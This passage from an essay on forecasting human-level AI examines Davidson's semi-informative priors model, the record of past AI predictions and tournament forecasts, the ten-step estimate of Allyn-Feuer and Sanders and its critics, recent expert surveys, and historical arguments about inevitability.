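| $100 million | 194 | 37 | 7% |
| $100 billion | 194 | 69 | 12% |

The lower budget is already out of date. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

Davidson's central figure for computation is higher, at 15%, because he averages these results with three estimates based on biology. In one, AGI has an even chance of arriving by the time developers use as much computation as a human brain performs in its first thirty years. Another uses the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past, about a hundred million billion times as much. He concedes that such comparisons depart from the spirit of a model meant to ignore how AI works.

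### Where 1 in 300 comes from

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input, and Davidson bases it on four reference classes. He considers the argument from each class fairly weak, and thinks a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
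| Ambitious goals of serious research fields | Above 1/3000; a cautious estimate is 1/300 and an optimistic one 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that research fields are now trying to build | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the ambitious goals, Davidson lists 11 successes that took a median of 75 years. In his model, that median corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/76. A supplement to the report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, describes the cases. Physicists went from not knowing about electrons in 1895 to a nearly complete theory of particles by 1970. Between 1927 and 1957, biologists went from not knowing what DNA did to understanding how it directs the making of proteins.

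These durations depend on their endpoints, which Davidson chose in hindsight. He follows steam power from the first commercial engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80% of American power. He follows solar panels from 1881 to 2017, when they supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity, a share no inventor in 1881 was aiming for. He follows flight from 1900 to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet in 1969, but if he had stopped at the Wrights' first flight, the duration would have been three years.

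A list of successes also suffers from a selection effect, as the supplement acknowledges. Davidson responds by cutting the first-trial probability by a factor of three, from about 1/100 to 1/300. The size of the cut is a judgement, equivalent to assuming that one ambitious goal in four succeeds within a century of serious effort. A base rate of one in ten would imply a first-trial probability of about 1/900 and a forecast for 2036 of 1.6%, while a base rate of one in two would imply about 1/100 and 8.9%. Davidson suggests that somebody collect the central aims of research fields, including the ones that failed, and count how many succeeded.

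RAND's 1964 forecasts show how much such a count would depend on which cases are included. Three of the eight developments checked earlier had arrived by 2026, which fits a first-trial probability of about 1/100. But governments were already working on two of the three, the Moon landing and satellite communication, when RAND asked its experts. Without those two, one of six arrived, which fits about 1/300, a third of the first estimate. Eight forecasts chosen because they were easy to check can't settle which probability is right.

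Davidson checks the method against the technologies that research fields are now attempting. If it gave every ambitious project a high chance, it would predict very many transformative inventions. He supposes that research fields were pursuing ten such technologies in 2020. If he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within a decade, he infers that the first-trial probability should be below 1/100. If he expects fewer than 0.25, the limit is 1/300. He gives very little weight to these exact figures.

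Past transformations of work and society give another upper limit on the yearly probability of AGI. AGI would be only one kind of transformation, so it can't be more likely in a given year than a transformation of any kind. Davidson assumes that two have occurred and that the yearly chance of another rises with the pace of technological progress, which gives a limit of 1/130. But he admits that perhaps no past development had an effect comparable to AGI's.

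The data are best for the mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts, a research group, looked at how long notable conjectures had taken to resolve, without selecting them for difficulty. It found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research, a rate at which half would be solved in about 118 years. Used alone, a first-trial probability of 1/170 would give AGI a 6.4% chance by 2036. Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI, and he is surely right, because a single proof can settle a precisely stated conjecture, while people still disagree about what would count as human-level AI.

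Davidson's reviewers proposed a much less encouraging class, very hard ambitions that people have had since ancient times. Their examples were immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the Moon. Only the last has happened. This list is also hand-picked, so although one success in six over thousands of years seems to make AGI very unlikely, adding powered flight would make it two in seven. Davidson also defines a trial as a year of sustained work by a serious research field, so years when people only wished for something don't count. People had dreamed of reaching the Moon for millennia before Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation, and they landed there 66 years later.

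### The range from 1% to 18%

Davidson's final figures are weighted averages of several versions of the model, with some weight on the possibility that AGI is impossible. He set the weights by intuition.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 or later |
| Weight on counting years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
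| Weight on counting research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on counting computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

These are the weights before any failures. Each failure then shifts weight towards the versions that gave it a higher probability, including the one in which AGI is impossible. As a result, a forecaster who starts out more hopeful can end up less hopeful. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 put 20% on AGI being impossible and, if it was possible, gave it a 1/10 chance of arriving in the first year. After 64 failures, the forecaster should be 67% sure that AGI is impossible and give it a 5.9% chance of arriving by 2036. With a first-year chance of 1/100 instead, the forecaster should be 29% sure that it is impossible and give it a 6.3% chance of arriving by 2036.

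Davidson also calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. No system met his definition by then, so 4.6% is now the better summary of his central view.

### Objections and replies

An obvious objection is that researchers build on earlier work, so the yearly chance of building AGI must have been close to zero in 1957 and higher later. Davidson discusses this at length in his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report.

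One answer is to start counting later, but a better one is to model AGI as several separate achievements, all of which are necessary. He tried this while keeping the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%. With two achievements, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with a hundred it rises to 6.9%. Requiring more achievements makes early success much less likely, so more of the fixed 25% falls in later years.

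This reply works only if nobody knows how many achievements are still missing. If a forecaster knows that three independent ones remain, the forecaster should multiply their probabilities, much as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten. Even with Laplace's generous starting point for each, the chance that all three arrive by 2036 is 0.8%. Davidson leaves such knowledge out because it requires a judgement about the state of AI research.

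Another reviewer was uncomfortable with using a single set of probabilities, because it can hide the difference between knowledge and ignorance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both give heads a 50% chance. Virtual successes solve part of this problem, because the first person has so many that ten tails in a row don't change their estimate, while the second has few and updates quickly. But a reader who sees only "8% by 2036" can't tell whether it reflects knowledge or ignorance, so it is more honest to report the range from 1% to 18%.

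The economist Robin Hanson opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by comparing ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout. Davidson lists his four inputs at the start of the final report, but his reasons for them are harder to find. The supplement explains the threefold cut for selection, which makes the difference between a forecast of 9% and one of 4%.

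Someone might also object that the method would give a fair chance to anything people have long hoped for, such as the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that a forecaster would choose different inputs for that, including an earlier start, a lower first-trial probability and more weight on its being impossible. This is a good defence of the formula, but it means that the forecaster must first judge what is plausible, and the formula only turns that judgement into a number. Davidson concedes a related weakness, that his inputs might hardly change if the goal were slightly easier or harder than AGI.

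More fundamentally, a "first trial" has no clear meaning for AI. Nobody in 1956 ran an experiment that could have produced AGI, and Davidson agrees that it could not have arrived in the first three years. If 1/300 is meant as the chance that AGI would arrive by 1957, that figure is far too high.

The first-trial probability makes more sense as shorthand for how long the whole effort might take. A value of 1/300 means a 25% chance of success within a century and even odds within 299 years. A forecaster can choose those figures directly and work backwards to the first-trial probability, and then the length of a trial doesn't affect the result. Measured in months, the same belief gives 192/(3,588 + 768 + 192), again 4.2%.

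That fixes the arithmetic, but a forecaster still has to estimate how long AGI should have seemed likely to take in 1956. Anyone making that estimate today knows that AGI didn't arrive in the next seventy years. If that knowledge leads them to choose a lower first-trial probability, the model counts the same failures twice.

### What the model leaves out

Davidson asks what a person should believe if they have been in isolation since 1956 and have received only a yearly note on how much research and computation has gone into AI and whether AGI has arrived. This person does not know what AI systems can do, how quickly the systems are improving, what they still fail at, or when researchers expect AGI.

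The model therefore uses almost nothing people have learned about AI since 2021. It counts 2025 the same way as 1957, as a year in which human-level AI failed to arrive. The yearly version would give 2.6% for the ten years after 2026 whether AI had stopped improving on the day Davidson published his report or could now do nine-tenths of all cognitive tasks. The versions that count research and computation would give different probabilities in those two cases, but only because spending on research and computation would have differed.

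Davidson left out evidence from AI's current abilities and from expert surveys so that readers could add it themselves. In 2021 he thought the wide gap between AI systems and human abilities should lower the forecast for the next few years, and surveys of experts should raise it for the coming decades. He also noted that a model like his is of little use when people can measure how much progress they have made and how fast they are making it, as they could with the number of transistors on a chip.

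A likelihood ratio can add the missing evidence. Here it is how many times more probable the progress since 2021 would be if AGI were going to arrive in the ten years after 2026 than if it were not. A ratio of 3 would raise the probability from 2.6% to about 7.5%, a ratio of 10 to 21%, and a ratio of 30 to 45%. Davidson's model provides no basis for choosing between these ratios.

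## The record of forecasts about AI

Researchers have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, and it did not arrive by any of the twentieth-century dates they predicted. More recent forecasts about narrower goals, such as winning a mathematics medal, have often given dates that were too late.

### The early promises

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, which would have meant human-level AI by 1985.

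*Life* magazine printed an even bolder forecast in 1970, quoting Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Simon's 1965 forecast is the safer example because he made it in his own book.

Famous promises about AI, like famous dismissals, are a biased sample because people remember the most embarrassing ones. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI, found by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and if the predictor named a year by which human-level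 AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that year.

Experts made 62 of these 95 predictions, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) and a similar share of the non-experts (13 of 33) expected human-level AI in 16 to 25 years. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped. They also rejected the claim that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives because they want it to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictors whose lifespan they could estimate chose a date within five years of their expected death.

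Armstrong and Sotala explain the poor record of these forecasts by pointing out that experts judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI for 2035 gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish problems that take grind from problems that take insight. Managers can estimate how long a familiar kind of work will take, but mathematicians rarely try to say when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many predictors treated AI as grind by assuming that it would arrive once computers were as powerful as brains, and they often didn't explain why no new insight would be needed.

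The collection covers only people who chose to publish a date, and people who think nobody can know the date have little reason to publish one. Armstrong made the judgement calls alone. When a prediction was about AI slightly below or far above human level, he used its date unchanged.

More importantly, the 15 failed forecasts could only have been too early, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012 and a forecast could fail only if its date had passed. Seven of the 95 predictors named years after 2100, and nothing that had happened by 2012 could have shown that those dates were too late.

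The resemblance between old and new predictions suggests only that the date people give depends little on how close the technology is, which is Yudkowsky's point about "far off". It doesn't show that the new predictions will fail. If people say "twenty years" in every decade, those who say it twenty years before human-level AI arrives will be right, though perhaps with no better reasons than the others had.

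### Milestones that came early

Forecasts of particular achievements can be checked sooner. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, told *Wired* that a machine would need "maybe ten years" to beat the best players. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

Journalists wrongly reported that AlphaGo had already beaten a better-known forecast, from the 2016 survey from which Ord took his date of 2061. The organisers asked AI researchers when a machine would beat the best Go players after practising on no more games than those players had, and the median answer was about 18 years. AlphaGo had won before the survey began, but the organisers guessed that it had played about a hundred million games, while Lee had played about 50,000. Its win therefore didn't meet the survey's condition, and the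 forecast doesn't count as a failure.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is a much better test. Its 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the scores. Three of the four AI questions were about standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students.

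| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its system had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators marked the answers from DeepMind's system, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its system's answers.

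If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But progress in language models drove all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Even well-calibrated forecasters will sometimes see an event happen that they gave a 2.3% chance.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. In the same tournament, they expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Albright found a similar split between computing and other fields.

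Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey that asked them about the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of these problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

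A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A score of five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%, so the jump in score may be weaker evidence about ability than it seems. The forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the best recorded score.

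The panel's next forecast was tested even sooner. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software task that a system can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

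### From medals to human-level AI

Forecasters who underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics and programming may be underestimating it for human-level AI as well. But early success at a narrow task has misled people before. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue played championship chess, which many had thought would require something like general intelligence. It did so by searching about 200 million positions a second, and it could do almost nothing else.

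The systems that surprised the forecasters of 2022 are more general than Deep Blue. Similar language models can solve competition problems, sit exams and write programs, so their early successes are better evidence about human-level AI than its victory was. Still, few jobs resemble an Olympiad problem, which comes with all the necessary information and an answer that someone can mark.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) calls this the gap between clean and messy work, and counts it among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. To measure it, researchers have had AI systems run simulated vending machines and organise live events, and have put AI managers in charge of a real café and a real shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The systems still struggle with complex tasks like these.

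The more often milestones would come early even if human-level AI were still far off, the less the surprises should change a forecast. If milestones were half as likely to come early when human-level AI was far off as when it was near, the surprises would raise the 2.6% from Davidson's yearly model only to about 5%.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risks, including those from AI, so the results offer little help in choosing whom to believe. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than extending the current trend. Participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues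 (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much.

One of the tournament's questions about AGI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Relying on one philosopher is a strange way to score a forecast, but the organisers needed some judge because people disagree about what would count as AGI.

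### Less than 1% by 2043

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made one of the most detailed cases that transformative AGI is very unlikely by 2043. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest that set the year and used the strict definition of transformative AGI, which covers running costs as well as ability. They grant that experts wrongly dismissed flight and spaceflight, but they point to AI researchers' long record of promising too much too soon. They also compare AGI with self-driving cars, which took far longer than their makers expected.

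Their estimate is the product of ten probabilities. The last column of the table shows how the total shrinks as each step comes in.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
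| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays that AI itself causes do not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

None of the ten numbers is extreme, and the lowest is 16%. Campbell's million-ton Moon rocket also came from assumptions that were each only somewhat pessimistic. A product of many factors is very sensitive to small changes in each of them. If each of the ten probabilities moved halfway towards 100%, their product would rise from 0.4% to about 12%.

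The multiplication itself is sound. For any list of steps that are all necessary,

P(all steps happen) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

The critics object to how people estimate the probability of each step. Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that forecasters should judge how likely each later step is as if all the earlier ones had happened, but that it is hard to revise one's beliefs enough for a hypothetical world. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him about even odds at each, or roughly 2% overall.

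By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%, according to *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an article on the same idea. The article accepts that Silver's 2% estimate might have been reasonable in advance. His more likely mistake was assuming that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only even odds at the fifth.

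Multiplying the chances of several requirements can distort a technology forecast when the requirements share a cause. Suppose a sceptic in 1936 lists five things that a Moon landing needs, such as large engines, guidance and a heat shield, and gives each a 50% chance. Multiplying them gives 3%. Now suppose that all five depend on whether a great power funds the work, which also has a 50% chance. Each item has an 80% chance with funding and a 20% chance without it. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of getting all five is now 16%. Once four have arrived, the fifth has a chance of about 80%, because the four successes make it almost certain that the work is being funded.

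Sanders replied to critics that he and Allyn-Feuer had used conditional probabilities throughout, and that their unconditional ones were far lower. The disagreement is therefore about whether they raised the probabilities of later steps enough. They probably didn't for war, where they were thinking mainly of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If chip production has already grown enormously, as their fifth step requires, much of it may be somewhere else. One of the two conceded that their estimate might be too close to today's distribution of factories. But raising the probability of avoiding war from 70% to 90% only raises their overall estimate from 0.4% to 0.5%.

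A more damaging criticism is that progress on one step can make up for failure on another. If the algorithms turn out to be much more efficient than the brain, AI will need fewer chips, less power and less money to run. In a reply to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, one critic compared their method to giving the sum of five random quantities a 1 in 32 chance of being above average, on the assumption that all five must be above average. The true chance is one half, because a high value of one quantity can offset a low value of another.

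The same critic thought the 16% for running costs rested on a huge overestimate of how much computing the brain does. He argued that, taken at face value, the estimate would make GPT-3 equivalent to a brain with about a thousand neurons. Sanders replied that they did not believe this, and that AI was already far better than brains at some tasks. The critic would have put the odds on the disputed point about brains closer to 50%. Using 50% for the whole step would raise the total to about 1.2%, so even a large change to the most doubtful number leaves the total low. It would be high only if the structure of the estimate changed, or many of the numbers changed at once.

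Another critic noticed that five of the ten steps covered bad surprises and none covered a good one. A war could slow AI down, but a race between governments could speed it up just as easily, as could a boom in investment or an expensive early AGI that turned out to be good at research. If each of these three had a 5% chance of putting a late project back on schedule, the total would rise to about 14%. The critic acknowledged that getting a project back on schedule would be harder than derailing it if most failures missed the deadline by decades, but even a 1% chance for each gives about 3%. One of the pair called it "very reasonable" to include such possibilities.

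The estimate also covers only *transformative* AGI. Sanders himself agreed that AGI by 2043 was much more likely than the transformative kind, since a human-level system that cost $100 an hour would fail the third step.

### Whether anyone still judges it unlikely

Most people who answer surveys about AI now expect human-level AI this century. The dates they give vary widely, and so does what they mean by human-level AI.

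| Who and when | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines that can take over every occupation | Median 2116 |
| Expert panel, April to May 2026 | AI that beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on 90% of its tasks, at up to five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
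| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI that passes a set of tests on a computer | August 2028 |
| The same website | General AI, with a harder set of tests that includes robotics | October 2032 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the survey behind the first two rows. The researchers work at RAND, and language models drafted most of the text for them to check. They attribute the 69-year gap to economic deployment, which they say full automation also requires. But in both cases the survey's organisers told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether people would adopt it. If machines could do every task better than people, they could also do every occupation, because an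 occupation is made of tasks. The two dates should therefore be close together, so at least one of them can't reflect much careful thought.

Between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, the median date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the median date for every occupation 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues find the same shift in forecasting websites and in models based on computing power, and think that agreement between methods strengthens the evidence. It would be stronger if the methods were independent, but forecasters read one another and all saw the same new language models. Individuals also move their forecasts in both directions. One *AI 2027* contributor moved his median for AGI from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier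 again.

The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. On that condition, the median expert gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, and the overall chance would reach 50% around 2057. These overall figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers.

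The experts were forecasting whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, not whether it would exist. This avoids the problem of defining AGI, but an earlier question of this type was misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* contained the error, and the institute revised the text after readers found it. A forecast that 30% of a panel will choose some description of the future is not a 30% chance that the description will come true. If everyone on the panel were sure that exactly 30% would choose it, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

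Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement among experts and the typical expert's own uncertainty each account for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. They also found that nearly all the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying. Sarma and colleagues note that some of those leaders expect AGI within one to four years.

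An 80% chance of human-level AI before 2100 is much less dismissive than Newcomb's view of the aeroplane. Many of the best-known sceptics doubt only the current methods. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and he works on other designs that he hopes will. Other sceptics put the chance of AGI within the next few years at less than one in a thousand, because they think current systems learn slowly and inefficiently and that making them larger won't help. These views are all compatible with expecting human-level AI by 2080.

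Some people did dismiss human-level AI outright. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that no machine could equal the human mind, a claim of impossibility like Comte's about the stars. Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system of a certain complexity contains a true statement that it can't prove, and Lucas claimed that a person could see that such a statement was true but a machine could not. Armstrong and Sotala reply that Lucas assumed a real computer program would behave like a perfectly consistent system of logic. People can reason despite being inconsistent, and a program might do the same.

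### The historical critique

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that technical knowledge can't settle disputes about AGI. They divide the participants into *transformationalists*, who expect AGI to transform society, and *sceptics*, who doubt that AI can or will live up to such hopes. They say the two camps differ mainly over three questions that an engineer's training doesn't answer: whether intelligence needs biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and what path technology follows over the long run.

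The transformationalists' argument that progress accelerates is more than a century old. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, and proposed a law of acceleration that he later extended to thought. He concluded that by 2025 at the latest, progress would become "a straight line to infinity". In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that superhuman machines were inevitable, though nobody could yet predict how they would come about. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later worked at Google, admits that any single technology eventually stops improving, but thinks that a faster one then replaces it. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

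Fisher and Severini call the belief that AGI is inevitable *strong* transformationalism, and say that it carries a heavy burden of proof. They are right, because "inevitable" is as absolute as "impossible", and Adams's date has now passed. Their *weak* version holds only that AGI is likely, and Bostrom's form of it depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Most of the forecasts in the table above are of this weaker kind. A person can hold the weak version without believing in a law of history, just as someone in 1950 could expect satellites because the V-2 had flown.

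Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a supposed law by asking whether it would have held if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, seems to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. A model that predicts the date of the next technological revolution from the dates of earlier ones works only if those revolutions would still have happened at about the same times, which is much harder to believe.

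In the 2022 tournament, months of argument changed few minds, which fits the claim that the disagreement is philosophical rather than technical. The surveys fit that claim less well. Evidence about the technology seems to change some forecasts, since researchers' median date for AI that can do every task moved by 13 years in a single year, and new language models are the obvious reason.

Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in AGI can be partly self-fulfilling. Vinge argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first because the winner would gain so much. A government or company that accepts this has a reason to hurry, and its spending brings the date closer. A confident forecast of AGI can also hasten it by persuading investors, much as Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy may have sped up its development a little by annoying Szilard.
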